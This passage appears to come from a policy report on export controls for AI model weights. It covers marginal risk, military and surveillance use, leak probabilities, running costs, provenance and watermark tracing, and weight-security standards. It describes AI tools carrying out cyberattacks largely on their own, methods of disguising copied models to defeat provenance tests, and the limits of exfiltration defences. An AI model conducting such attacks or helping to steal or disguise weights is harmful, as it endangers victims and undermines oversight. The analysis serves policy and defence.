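AI-enabled attacks can also harm people who had no part in anyone's choice of AI supplier. *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* (Martin, 2026) describes an attack in late 2026 that reportedly disrupted payroll, medical reimbursements and other staff services at the Commission for more than ten days. The EU's cybersecurity team reportedly traced it to ARTEX, an open-source program that uses a language model to carry out attacks largely on its own. Microsoft has since found hackers linked to China and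 North Korea using the same program, according to Help Net Security's *Canada warns public websites could go offline after detecting AI-enabled cyberattack* (2026). To judge whether a recipient control would have protected the Commission's employees, investigators would need to know which model ARTEX was using and how the attackers had obtained it.

### What could the attacker have done anyway?

Refusing a buyer prevents only the harm that the buyer could not have caused by other means. Just Security's proposal to judge models by their marginal risk is based on this point. Suppose the dangerous buyer in the example already has tools that give it a 9 percent chance of causing the harm, and the new model raises the chance to 10 percent. The sale then adds an expected harm of 20 rather than 200. Selling to all ten buyers produces a net gain of 62, and refusing the dangerous one raises the gain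 to 72. Screening therefore adds only 10, which is less than the 16 lost if an official wrongly refuses two careful buyers.

Judged this way, the danger from K3 looks smaller. When Moonshot released it, attackers could already download GLM-5.2, which K3 beat by 8 percentage points on ExploitBench and six steps on the simulated network. The attackers in GTG-1002 relied on tools that were mostly free. Woodward and Rogoyski wrote in August 2026 that the campaigns so far had exploited familiar weaknesses such as default passwords and unpatched systems, and that AI did not yet give attackers access to well-secured systems. The December test casts doubt on that last claim, at least for the best closed models.

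However, if each developer measures marginal risk only against the best model already available, every release may look harmless while the total danger grows. K3 would have seemed acceptable because GLM-5.2 was already available, and K3's successor would seem acceptable because K3 is. A regulator could avoid this by keeping a fixed baseline, such as what attackers could do before any open-weight model could assist them. The regulator would then know how much danger the whole series had created, but refusing the next model would be no more effective, because attackers would still have the previous ones.

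The best evidence on marginal risk in biology comes from a randomised trial. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) assigned 153 novices to work either with language models or with ordinary internet resources alone on laboratory tasks that together represented producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Four people (5.2 percent) in the group with models completed the core tasks, compared with five (6.6 percent) in the internet group.

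The result counts against the idea that a model in mid-2025 could turn a beginner into a competent virologist, but it does not rule out a smaller effect. So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the completion rate. The group with models also did somewhat better on most individual tasks. The researchers estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes no benefit.

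Hendrycks and colleagues report that some models without safeguards already exceed experts on many virology tests. The trial helps to interpret this claim, because it shows that a model can answer questions better than an expert without giving a beginner the expert's practical skills. But the trial used models now more than a year old, and it tested novices. A trained biologist with bad intentions might need help only with the few steps they do not know.

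### Armies and police forces

Armies and police forces have already adapted models that foreign companies gave away. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had used an early version of Llama, Meta's open-weight model, to build ChatBIT, a tool for gathering intelligence and supporting operational decisions. They trained it on about 100,000 records of military dialogue, although Meta's licence prohibited military use. Reuters also found Chinese papers on using Llama for electronic warfare and police work. Meta replied that a single outdated model was irrelevant when China was investing so heavily in its own AI.

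In February 2025, OpenAI reported that it had closed the accounts of users who wanted help with surveillance software. The users said the software searched Western social media for calls to protest against China and sent reports to Chinese security services. It appeared to run on Llama. OpenAI could withdraw its hosted model from these users, but nobody could withdraw the Llama model they had apparently downloaded.

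The evidence comes mostly from research papers, sales claims and prototypes. It shows that military institutions want these models, but it reveals little about how much the models have improved their operations. China's army also needs American models less than it did in 2024. Reuters reported in 2025 that Norinco, a state-owned arms company, had shown a military vehicle that used DeepSeek. An American company can still keep its best model from China's army by not publishing the weights, but the army will have another model to use.

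It is hard to separate civilian from military uses of any general-purpose product, and especially of a language model. A model that can summarise patient records for a hospital can also summarise intercepted messages for an intelligence service. A seller can ask the buyer to promise how it will use the model, but cannot check once the buyer has the file. Officials may therefore refuse to let particular organisations have the model. That is easier with an arms factory than with a university that does both medical and military research. A government that cannot tell civilian from military recipients may restrict everyone, as the United States did in June 2026 when it cited military-intelligence use in its order to Anthropic.

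The externality argument is also weaker for military uses. A terrorist who releases a pathogen harms almost everybody, but a model that improves a country's air defences hurts that country's enemies and helps its allies. American and Chinese officials could therefore both count the harm to people outside the sale and arrive at opposite lists of dangerous buyers. A country may still be sensible to keep models from a rival army, but doing so protects its own position more than it protects outsiders in general.

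When a government buys surveillance products, the people who suffer may be those it governs. In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman (2023) studied international deals in facial-recognition AI, which identifies people from camera images. Chinese companies were the largest exporters. Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to buy from China, particularly in years of domestic unrest. They found no similar pattern in American AI exports. The purchases from China also coincided with declines in the quality of the buyers' political institutions.

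The study supports the claim that a buyer's identity predicts how it will use AI, and controls on recipients depend on that claim. It does not prove that the imports caused the decline. A government that fears its citizens might buy cameras and weaken the courts in the same year, and it might have weakened the courts even without the cameras. American controls also would not have stopped the sales, because the sellers were Chinese and their government did not object. The evidence may not fully apply to the general-purpose models that countries are now acquiring, because a facial-recognition system is narrower than a language model and depends on cameras and databases.

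### Who decides which buyers are dangerous?

Someone has to decide which recipients to trust, and so far the countries that make the models have decided alone. The 2025 American framework gave eighteen close allies preferential access, nearly shut out countries under arms embargoes, and capped the computing power that a middle tier, including allies such as Portugal, could import. Woodward and Rogoyski add that the June 2026 order had no published criteria and at first made no exception for allies. The French president responded that European governments could not build on models that somebody might switch off overnight.

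A buyer excluded by such a list may lose the means to defend itself. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that access to the best models is becoming part of national cyber defence, so a country is at a disadvantage if its enemies have them and its own defenders do not. In the example, the total loss from refusing a careful buyer could exceed the 10 that the buyer would have gained, because criminals can use weak hospitals and banks in one country as a base for attacking others. An official who would be blamed for a misused model, but not for an attack that a refused country failed to stop, has a reason to refuse too often.

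Control also gives other countries a motive to find another supplier, and each new supplier makes later refusals less effective. The United States once deliberately degraded the civilian signal of GPS, its satellite navigation system, and kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe, Russia and China spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems, even though many European countries were American allies. Woodward and Rogoyski expect countries to respond to control over AI in the same way.

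Published criteria, a right of appeal and joint decisions by several governments would answer part of this objection. One precedent is the Australia Group, in which countries coordinate their controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons. But governments will find it easier to agree on a short list of dangerous abilities than on a list of dangerous countries. The ban that Hendrycks and colleagues suggest on open-weight models with a virologist's skills would apply to anyone who published one, so governments would not have to agree on whether China or the United States is trustworthy.

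It would need an agreed test of what counts as an expert virologist, and somebody with the authority to apply it before publication. The assessment of K3 shows that government testers can examine a foreign open-weight model while its weights are still private, if its developer offers hosted access first. The assessment appeared four days before Moonshot's promised deadline for publishing the weights, but neither the British nor the American institute had the power to make Moonshot, a company in Beijing, delay publication.

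## What changes when a copy costs almost nothing?

Moonshot published K3's weights on 27 July 2026, as it had promised. The same day, Willison (2026) noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that seven companies were already selling access to the model through OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models, and that most charged Moonshot's own price. Free traders and supporters of control agree that copying a model costs almost nothing, but they draw opposite conclusions from it.

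### What arms control relies on

Governments can control weapons partly because weapons are hard to make. Few plants can build combat aircraft or enrich uranium, so officials know where to look and whom to negotiate with. Large numbers of weapons are also hard to hide. Under the 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, governments declared how many tanks, artillery pieces and aircraft they held, and let foreign inspectors count them.

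Weapons also wear out, and they need ammunition and spare parts. The United States sold Iran F-14 fighters in the 1970s and stopped supplying parts after the 1979 revolution. Iran kept some of them flying for decades by stripping others, smuggling parts and making its own, but it could not replace the aircraft it lost. The embargo worked slowly and incompletely, but its effect grew over time.

A weights file has none of these limits. Anyone with a copy and a spare disk can make another that works just as well. K3 fits on a pocket-sized two-terabyte drive, so a government that declared ten copies could hold a thousand without inspectors finding out. The file does not wear out and needs no ammunition or spare parts.

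Stout compares AI models with quantum computers, which the United States placed under export controls in 2024. Those machines need special refrigerators and shielding against vibration and electromagnetic noise, so officials have bulky equipment to trace. He thinks controls are most likely to work on equipment of that kind and far less likely to work on model weights.

### How long it takes to send a model

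K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At 4 bits each, they come to 11.2 trillion bits, or 1.4 terabytes. A connection that carries 1 gigabit (a billion bits) a second would send them in just over 3 hours.

The file that Moonshot released is a little larger, at 1.56 terabytes, and takes about three and a half hours. Unsloth's *Kimi K3 - How to Run Locally*, a guide from a company that makes software for running and adapting models, explains why. Only K3's "experts", the specialised blocks that contain most of its weights, use a 4-bit format called MXFP4. The remaining weights take up 16 bits each. Moonshot adapted the model to the 4-bit format during the later stages of training, so the 4-bit file is the full product rather than a lower-quality version.

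Transferring the file would take about a day and a half on a slower connection of 100 megabits a second, and about 21 minutes on a fast commercial connection of 10 gigabits a second. Copies can also multiply quickly, since every recipient can send the file to others. If each holder passes it to one new person every three and a half hours, one copy becomes 1,024 in 35 hours.

### The chance of at least one leak

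Imagine that a developer gives its weights to *n* approved recipients, and that each has a probability *p* of leaking them in any year. One recipient gets through a year without a leak with probability 1 − *p*. If the recipients' risks are independent, the chance that all of them get through *t* years is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *nt* times. The chance of at least one leak is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)^(*nt*)

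If each of 20 recipients has a 2 percent chance of a leak each year, the chance of at least one leak is about 33 percent over one year and 87 percent over five. A leak becomes more likely than not after about 21 months.

| Recipients | One year, 2% risk each | Five years, 2% risk each | Five years, 0.1% risk each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 10% | 0.5% |
| 5 | 10% | 40% | 2.5% |
| 20 | 33% | 87% | 10% |
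| 100 | 87% | Over 99.9% | 39% |

If 20 recipients each had a 2 percent annual risk of diversion, there would be two diversions on average over five years. If each diversion involved one missile, two missiles would be loose. The same risks matter much more with a model, because one leak is enough to supply everyone who wants it. The developer therefore has to worry about the chance of any leak, which depends heavily on the least careful recipient.

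These numbers are illustrative. Nobody has a reliable estimate of *p*, because few leaks are known and some thefts probably go unnoticed. The developer also holds a copy, so it should count itself among the recipients.

An organisation's risk depends on how many of its people can access the model. Fifty employees who each had a 0.04 percent chance of leaking it in a year would together produce the 2 percent. In April 2026, Fortune (2026) described reports that a group had been using Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview without permission since its release. Anthropic had limited the model to 40 companies, but a security executive interviewed by Fortune thought that thousands of people at those companies probably had access, which made a leak nearly inevitable. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a contractor's systems. The group had reportedly obtained hosted access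 and not the weights, so Anthropic could still shut it out.

Recipients may also fail together, for instance because they all use the same security software. In the extreme case, either all 20 leak or none does, so the chance of a leak is the same as for a single recipient, about 10 percent in five years. The effect is milder when officials do not know how good the required security is. If all recipients have the same annual risk, equally likely to be 0.1 percent or 3.9 percent, the average is still 2 percent, but the five-year chance of a leak falls from 87 percent to 54 percent.

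Correlation therefore makes a leak less likely for a given average risk, because the failures bunch together. But shared software may also raise *p*, because a flaw that exposes 20 copies is more useful to attackers than one that exposes a single copy, so they will put more resources into finding it.

### Why nobody can take a copy back

The leak of LLaMA, an early version of Meta's Llama models, suggests that 2 percent a year can be far too low. On 24 February 2023 Meta offered the weights to researchers who applied for access and agreed not to use them commercially. A week later somebody leaked them on the message board 4chan, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI. Users soon put the model on public sites, and Meta filed takedown requests. One user ran the largest version, with 65 billion parameters, on a single accelerator (a specialised AI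 chip), and Willison ran a smaller one on a laptop.

A model from the French company Mistral later leaked through a customer with early access. Mistral's co-founder Arthur Mensch blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of that customer, VentureBeat reported. The leaked copy carried a watermark, which may help an owner trace a leak but does not retrieve the file.

Takedown requests do not remove copies from private disks. To undo a leak, an owner would have to get every holder to delete their copy. If a thousand people hold copies and each is 99 percent likely to delete theirs, the chance that all of them do is about 1 in 23,000.

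Governments have had more success recovering weapons. In the 1980s the United States gave shoulder-fired Stinger missiles to Afghan fighters, and it later paid to get some of them back. Each missile bought back or fired left one fewer in circulation. A government that bought back a weights file could not know whether the seller had kept a copy, and the seller could keep selling it.

The harm from a leak can fade even though the file remains, but it fades more slowly for some abilities than for others. Mensch described the leaked Mistral model as an old one, and a better model may soon make a leaked file uninteresting to most people. The danger from hacking also falls as software makers fix the flaws the model can find. A model that could help someone produce a pathogen might stay dangerous for much longer, because nobody can fix the human body's weaknesses the way they fix software.

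### Running a model is not free

Copying K3 takes a few hours and a disk, but running it takes expensive hardware. At 4 bits per parameter, the weights alone would fill at least 18 accelerators with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and the file Moonshot released would fill 20. According to Moonshot's model card, K3 uses only 104 billion parameters, about 4 percent of the total, to produce each token. But it uses 16 of its 896 experts for each token, and the next token may need different ones, so the operator wants all of them in fast memory.

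A working system needs more room than this to store information about each conversation in progress. Spheron (2026), a company that rents out chips, describes a set-up of 32 accelerators with 80 gigabytes of memory each. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the engineers behind vLLM, a widely used program for running models, reports that K3 also fits, barely, on one machine with eight of Nvidia's newer B300 chips. In November 2026 Spheron rented out such a machine for $53.92 an hour, a low rate that usually lets the provider take the machine back at short notice. At that rate, a day costs about $1,300 and a year about $472,000.

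Heavy use requires far more hardware. Moonshot recommends at least 64 linked AI chips for serving K3 efficiently. QuantTrio's *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit*, a compressed version of the model, handled 64 simultaneous requests on eight Nvidia H200 chips, producing 800 to 900 tokens a second in total, or about 13 per request. At that rate, a ministry whose staff made 10,000 requests at once would need roughly 1,250 chips. A large installation would probably use its chips more efficiently, but the ministry would still need a data centre.

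Compression weakens this limit. Engineers can store each weight with fewer bits, which shrinks the file but makes the model less accurate. They can also remove parts of the model. *Kimi-K3-REAP640-IQ1_S-GGUF* describes a version of K3 that runs on a single desktop Mac with 512 gigabytes of memory, and reports that it solved real programming tasks. Its developers started with one of Unsloth's compressed copies and deleted 256 of the 896 experts in each layer, choosing those that K3 hardly used for English and programming. They deliberately sacrificed its Chinese and Japanese.

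| Version of K3 | Size | Time to send at 1 gigabit a second | 80-gigabyte accelerators needed to hold it | Effect of compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released file | 1,560 GB | 3.5 hours | 20 | None |
| Unsloth, about 2 bits | 861 GB | 1.9 hours | 11 | Same first choice of next token as the original 90% of the time |
| Unsloth, about 1 bit | 594 GB | 1.3 hours | 8 | Same first choice 79% of the time |
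| With 256 experts removed | 441 GB | 1 hour | 6 | Further losses, mainly outside English and programming |

It is hard to tell how much ability these copies lose. Agreement on the next token doesn't measure how well a copy performs a task. A different word may also be acceptable, but small errors can add up over a long piece of work. QuantTrio claims no benchmark results for its version. Nobody appears to have repeated the British and American hacking tests on a compressed K3, so the original's results may overstate what someone with a desktop computer could do.

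Unsloth says that a computer with too little memory can still run the model by reading parts of it from disk, but much more slowly. That would be too slow for a hospital, though an attacker willing to wait might still use it.

Hardware will get cheaper too. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an estimate that hardware costs fall by about 30 percent a year. If that continued, the machine that rents for $54 an hour would rent for about $9 an hour in five years. The paper also reports that the price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold in under two years. The cost of running a leaked model would not fall that fast, because much of the saving probably came from newer, smaller models that do the same work.

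Some harmful uses need little computing power. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found in March 2026 that the best public models could complete more than half of a realistic simulated attack on a company, and that a full attempt cost about £65. At that price, 10,000 attempts would cost £650,000, which a government or a rich criminal group could afford. By contrast, an agency that wanted a large model to read every citizen's messages each day would need a great many chips, however it had obtained the weights.

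### Is denial futile or urgent?

Stout concludes that controls on weights cannot work because copying them costs almost nothing. He points out that open models are already on computers around the world and bring in no revenue for an embargo to cut off. Supporters of control conclude from the same fact that someone must guard a dangerous model before its first release. After the LLaMA leak, US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal complained to Meta that it had apparently done little vetting and that the model was now available to anyone "without monitoring or oversight" (*Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, a 2023 press release from Hawley's office).

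Stout's conclusion follows when an equally capable model is already public. Refusing to sell somebody a model like K3 achieves very little now that they can download K3, and it may even make them harder to watch. Gomes argues that restrictions push people away from providers who keep records and towards private copies that nobody monitors. He cites a 2025 survey in which 69 percent of organisations suspected, or had evidence, that employees were using prohibited AI tools. But those employees could easily find another tool, so the survey is weak evidence of what happens when a government withholds a model that has no public equal.

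The case for guarding such a model is much stronger when only the developer and a few careful recipients hold it. If five holders each have a 0.1 percent annual risk of a leak, the chance of a leak within five years is only 2.5 percent. Cheap copying is then a reason to spend more on security, because a single leak would do so much damage. If 100 holders each have a 2 percent annual risk, a leak within a year is likely, and the developer would do better to cut the number of copies than to write stricter contracts.

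How soon others publish an equally capable model also matters. If Barry is right that open models are six or seven months behind at hacking, 20 recipients, each with a 2 percent annual risk of leaking a model, have only about a 21 percent chance of leaking it before a public substitute appears. In most cases, the substitute would end the developer's exclusive hold before a leak did. Better security can't prevent that unless the makers of open models also hold back.

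Whether a government can do anything after a leak depends on how much computing power the harmful use needs. If one rented machine is enough, the last good chance for control is before the weights leak. If the use takes thousands of chips, a government may still be able to restrict the chips. Gomes therefore wants controls built into the hardware, and would let weights circulate widely. His proposal suits large-scale uses much better than it suits an attack that costs £65 or a compressed model on a desktop computer.

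Supporters of control also argue that a government can't undo a model's release, whereas if it refuses, it can still allow the release a year later. Suppose a model would bring its users 50 a year in benefits but has a one in ten chance of causing outsiders 1,000 in harm, and another year of testing would reveal whether it is harmful. If the government waits a year, users would lose 50 in benefits, but outsiders would avoid an expected harm of 100. The argument fails if testing would not find the danger, or if somebody else publishes an equally capable model in the meantime.

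Refusal can also have permanent effects. A hospital cannot treat last year's patients with a model it receives this year, and a country that built its own supplier in response to a refusal will not close it when the refusal ends.

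## Can a copied model be traced?

A seller that could trace copies of its model would have less reason to refuse a buyer it doubts, because it could catch the buyer breaking a promise. It would need to find out where the copies are, who leaked the first one, and what their holders are using them for. Researchers have become good at recognising a copy once somebody has found it, but finding one is much harder.

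### A shipment without papers

Smuggled chips leave plenty of evidence. In October 2025, a Houston businessman and his company pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful exports. Over about eight months, they and others had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. According to a December 2025 press release from the U.S. Department of Justice, *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, they falsified shipping papers to hide what the goods were and who would receive them. They also received more than $50 million in wire transfers from China.

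Prosecutors charged two other men, who had not been tried when the department announced the case. Prosecutors allege that members of the network bought chips through front buyers, used American warehouses to replace Nvidia's labels with those of a fake company, and declared the goods as generic computer parts. Investigators therefore had boxes, labels, warehouses, customs forms and bank records to examine. This evidence led to seizures and convictions, though some chips still reached mainland China and Hong Kong.

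The only trace of a stolen or resold weights file may be the payment, if there is one. Without the secret key, an encrypted file is practically indistinguishable from random digits, so a customs officer who finds an encrypted drive cannot tell whether it holds K3, a film archive or a company's payroll. Its size is a weak clue, because studios, laboratories and firms backing up their records also move terabytes. A file sent over the internet would be hard to pick out because so much other traffic is encrypted too.

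Governments could instead look for the computers that run the model. That may work for a large data centre, which needs a lot of power and cooling, but probably not for a small installation. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how governments could check that others are obeying a halt to AI research. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster in the world with the computing capacity of eight H100 chips. K3 needs more than eight H100s, but it fits on a single machine with eight newer chips.

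Copies on public websites are easier to find, but Gomes reports that Hugging Face alone hosted more than two million public models by 2025. An investigator searching the site would need to recognise a copy even if somebody had renamed it and trained it further.

### Comparing two sets of weights

An investigator with both models' weight files could check whether they are identical, but further training can change nearly every weight. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) introduces a provenance test that works despite such changes. The test uses statistics to assess whether one model derives from another.

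The test depends on how training begins. Each layer of a language model contains thousands of small calculating units. Developers start from random weights, so chance determines which unit does which job. Two models trained separately will have their units in unrelated orders, even if the developers used the same data. A copy normally keeps the original order, even after further training.

The researchers take the same layer from both models and pair the units one to one, so that partners are as similar as possible. If the models are unrelated, the pairing is a random shuffle. If one is a copy, unit 1 tends to pair with unit 1, unit 2 with unit 2, and so on. Even a layer of only ten units has about 3.6 million possible pairings, and only one of them is a perfect match. The researchers combine the evidence from all the layers into a p-value, which is the probability of a match at least this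 close if the models were unrelated.

The researchers tested the method on 21 models with the same design as Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama. These formed 210 pairs, of which 69 were related. The method identified all 69, with p-values too small for ordinary computer arithmetic to represent. One of the models, Llemma, was made by training Llama 2 on another 750 billion tokens, 37.5 percent of the number used to train Llama 2 itself.

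Such small p-values matter when an investigator has many models to check. If they compared a stolen model with two million unrelated ones and treated any p-value below 1 percent as a match, about 20,000 would match by chance. With a threshold of one in a billion, the expected number of false matches would be 0.002, and the test would still have identified all 69 related pairs.

Someone who disguises a copied model can defeat the exact test without making the model any worse. Zhu and colleagues therefore built a second test, which compares two parts of each unit that have to stay together for the model to work. It separated all the related pairs of models from the 141 unrelated pairs, and it still worked when the researchers replaced individual layers and trained the replacements from scratch. It can also match models of different designs and show which layers one took from another. However,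 its error rate is based on experiments, not a proof, and a cleverer disguise might defeat it.

The researchers also checked whether similar training could cause a false alarm. They trained two models on the same data from different random starting points and compared them at four stages with four tests. One of the 16 p-values fell below 5 percent, about what chance would produce.

The comparison does not detect distillation. Zhu and colleagues count a distilled model as independent if it started from its own random weights, even if it learned everything from another model's answers. Their method therefore could not show whether Moonshot distilled Anthropic's Fable. A provider has to look for distillation in its own records of accounts and requests.

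### Questioning the suspect

Investigators can often query a suspect model but cannot see its weights. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for such cases. Membership inference means working out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2016) defined this problem. A palimpsest is a parchment that has been erased and reused but still shows traces of the older text.

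Developers usually shuffle their training data, and models tend to memorize best what they were trained on last. The original developer, who knows the order of the data, runs a large sample of the training passages through the suspect model and measures the probability it assigns to each one. If the suspect model is a copy, it should assign slightly higher probabilities to passages from late in the original training. A model trained independently should show no such pattern, because the order was random.

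The pattern is faint. The researchers typically found correlations between 0.001 and 0.1, where 1 is perfect, so the developer needs many passages to detect it. If the correlation is 0.01 and the developer tests 10,000 passages, chance alone would produce such a result about one time in six. With a million passages, that probability falls far below one in a billion.

Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 models made by further training open models from two families, Pythia and OLMo. The p-value was at most about one in 100 million in all but six cases. Three of the Pythia models with the weakest results had also lost a good deal of quality during further training. Using the same method, the team also found an apparent mistake in the documentation of a Pythia model that researchers often use, which seems to have been trained on a different version of the data than its developers stated.

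Further training weakens the evidence, but asking more questions can make up for it. After an OLMo model had trained on another 544 billion tokens, the researchers used 64 million tokens of questions and still got a p-value below one in 10 billion. For a later version that had trained on another 2.3 trillion tokens, they used 256 million tokens of questions and got a p-value below one in 10,000. A company that ran a stolen model as a service might notice so many questions and block them.

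The largest model in these experiments had 12 billion parameters, and K3 has more than 200 times as many. The developer must also have kept a record of the training order, and may have to reveal some of it to convince a court. Many developers are reluctant to disclose their training data because of copyright claims and competitors. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest revealing the order of only some passages, such as those from Wikipedia.

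Recognising a model from text it has already written is even harder. One version of the test looks in that text for phrases from the training data. For text from the unmodified Pythia model, the median p-value was 0.3 with 640,000 tokens, which is no evidence, and 0.00026 with 19.2 million. After the model had trained for 43 percent longer, the median was 0.29 even with 19.2 million tokens.

A more sensitive version requires the developer to repeat the last part of training with the data in a different order. It needed only 320 tokens from a very small model, but it lost its ability to detect a copy after the model was trained further on as little as 1 percent of the original amount of data. Neither version could reliably show that a few social media posts came from a stolen model.

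### Which recipient let it out?

Provenance tests cannot identify which recipient leaked a model when all the recipients hold the same file. Zhu and colleagues confirmed that Miqu-70B, the leaked Mistral model, derived from Meta's Llama 2, but their test could not show which customer had released it. To trace a leak to a customer, a developer needs to put a different mark in each copy before delivery.

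One kind of mark is a secret question and answer. The developer picks a random question and a random string of characters for each recipient, then trains that recipient's copy to answer the question with the string. If a leaked copy appears, the developer asks it every question to see which one it answers with the matching string. If the string is 64 random binary digits, an unrelated model would produce it by chance about once in 18 billion billion tries.

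A match is therefore strong evidence, but a missing match proves little, because further training or tampering may have erased the mark. Kuditipudi and colleagues report that further training often destroys a related kind of mark, one that leaves a pattern in the text a model writes. The developer must also plan ahead and alter the model to add a mark. Marks cannot identify who passes on a published open-weight model, because everyone downloads the same file.

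Even a clear match shows only which copy the model came from, not who leaked it. If thieves stole a hospital's copy, the mark would point to the hospital. A dishonest developer could also frame a customer, because it knows all the marks. An independent body could reduce that risk by generating the marks and keeping the list, but someone would still have to show how the file leaked.

| Method | What the investigator needs | What a match shows | After further training |
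|---|---|---|---|
| A mark in each copy | Access to the suspect, and the list of marks | Which recipient's copy leaked | The mark may disappear |
| Comparing weights | Both weights files | One model derives from the other, or both from a common ancestor | Worked after another 750 billion tokens |
| Questioning the suspect | The suspect's answers and the original training order | The suspect derives from the original | Worked after another 2.3 trillion tokens, with many more questions |
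| Examining text alone | Usually a great deal of text, and the original training order | The text came from the model or a derivative | Weakens quickly |

All of these methods require access to the suspected copy or to a lot of its output. If an army runs a copied model on a closed network, outsiders can't compare its weights, ask it questions or collect text it has written. Even when a developer identifies one leaked copy, any other copies continue to work.

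### How well do developers guard the weights?

An undetected theft is the hardest case for tracing because the owner doesn't know there is a copy to look for. RAND's 2024 report gave developers and governments a common scale for protection against theft. It identified 38 distinct ways of attacking a developer and defined five security levels, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report. A developer at level 1 can stop amateurs, while one at level 5 could plausibly withstand a top-priority operation by the most capable states.

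Developers do not publish their security levels. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker guessed that most frontier companies were finishing level 2 and moving to level 3, which covers organised criminals and disloyal employees. Anthropic's policy in 2025 was consistent with a middling level. According to the policy as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Anthropic aimed to be well protected against most thieves, including criminal gangs, corporate spies and its own staff. The policy covered state-sponsored attackers only if they used broad, untargeted methods, and Anthropic expected to need a higher standard against determined states.

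*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out draft requirements for level 5, written with help from security staff at AI companies and former government officials. The requirements assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 people, skills years ahead of public knowledge and a budget of up to $1 billion. Developers would have to keep their most important models on a network with no outside connection, require two people to approve critical operations, and physically limit how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights.

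Because the model file is large, the speed limit makes it slow to steal. At 1 megabit a second, a thief would need about 144 days to extract K3's published file. Unsloth's smallest compressed version would take 55 days, so the limit would have to be tighter if a thief could shrink the model before sending it. The limit also makes legitimate work harder, because a developer training a model across several sites has to move a lot of data between them.

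Thiergart and colleagues want developers to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029. They acknowledge that current commercial chips lack some of the necessary protections, and they do not know whether companies can vet their staff well enough without government help. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) ranks protecting weights from the most capable attackers among the hardest problems in AI security.

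People remain a weak point. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked experts how attackers might obtain the know-how behind models. The experts considered it highly feasible for even the least capable attackers to spy through personal contacts or exploit lapses by staff. Employees cannot pass on a terabyte of weights in conversation, as they can with know-how, but some need access to the file.

The LLaMA and Mistral leaks became public because somebody posted the files. An intelligence service that stole a model would want to keep it secret, to protect its methods and to deny the model to others. The number of known leaks is therefore a poor guide to how often states succeed in stealing models.

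Each foreign recipient makes a model harder to protect. A developer that spends heavily on level 5 protection gains little if it sends a copy to a ministry at level 2, because a thief can steal the ministry's copy instead. The ministry would need similar buildings, staff checks and network limits, which may cost more than the model is worth to it.

### Promises about use

An export licence often depends on the buyer's promise to use a product for a stated purpose. If a hospital imports chips, an inspector can visit and count them. If it imports a model, the inspector can confirm that the hospital is using it as promised, but the hospital cannot prove that nobody else has a copy. The army, for example, may have one on another network.

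Stronger inspection rights would help only a little. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, governments can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in a member country, and the host has no right to refuse, but Scher notes that no government has ever used this power. An inspector looking for a hidden model would also need to know which of a country's many computers to examine.

The public has learned about military use mostly from what the users revealed. Reporters learned about ChatBIT, the Chinese military tool built on Llama, from papers its developers had published. Scher lists 28 possible ways to verify limits on AI research, including rewards for informants. One precedent is the American securities regulator, which gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. An informant inside an army might reveal a copied model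 that no technical test could reach, but a government cannot count on finding such an informant.

Gomes favours chips that can securely report which software they are running. This could identify an unapproved model on a new chip, but older chips without the feature would remain in use for years. The report also would not show what the model is being used for, since a hospital and an intelligence service may run the same file on the same kind of chip.

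If the seller asks the same ten buyers, nine careful and one dangerous, to promise civilian use but cannot check, all ten will promise. The chance that any one of them is dangerous is still one in ten, so the seller can judge buyers only by what it already knows about them. This supports refusing a buyer with a bad record or close ties to a hostile army, whatever it promises.

The same example supports the free traders' complaint that recipient controls bind only honest buyers. The nine careful buyers will keep records, restrict access and give up useful collaborations to comply with the licence, while the dangerous buyer will sign it and ignore its conditions. If officials then refuse every buyer they cannot verify, they will also turn away many careful ones, because a careful buyer cannot prove that it has no second copy.

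The complaint is strongest against conditions that apply after a sale. Refusing the sale stops a dishonest buyer too, unless it can get an equally good model elsewhere. Conditions can also restrain a dishonest company if it has something to lose. Suppose a licensee could earn $10 million by reselling its copy undetected but would instead pay $100 million if the developer identified it. The resale is worth the risk only if the chance of being identified is below about 9 percent, so even an unreliable mark could deter the licensee. An army that plans to keep its copy on a closed network has little reason to worry about the mark.

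## Does selling access instead of copies keep the seller in control?

A developer that sells only hosted access doesn't give customers copies of the model, so it has none to trace. Like a telephone company, it can stop serving a customer at any time.

### What the provider can see and stop

A provider can refuse requests and close accounts. It can also check who a customer is before opening an account, limit the number of requests and look for suspicious patterns across many accounts.

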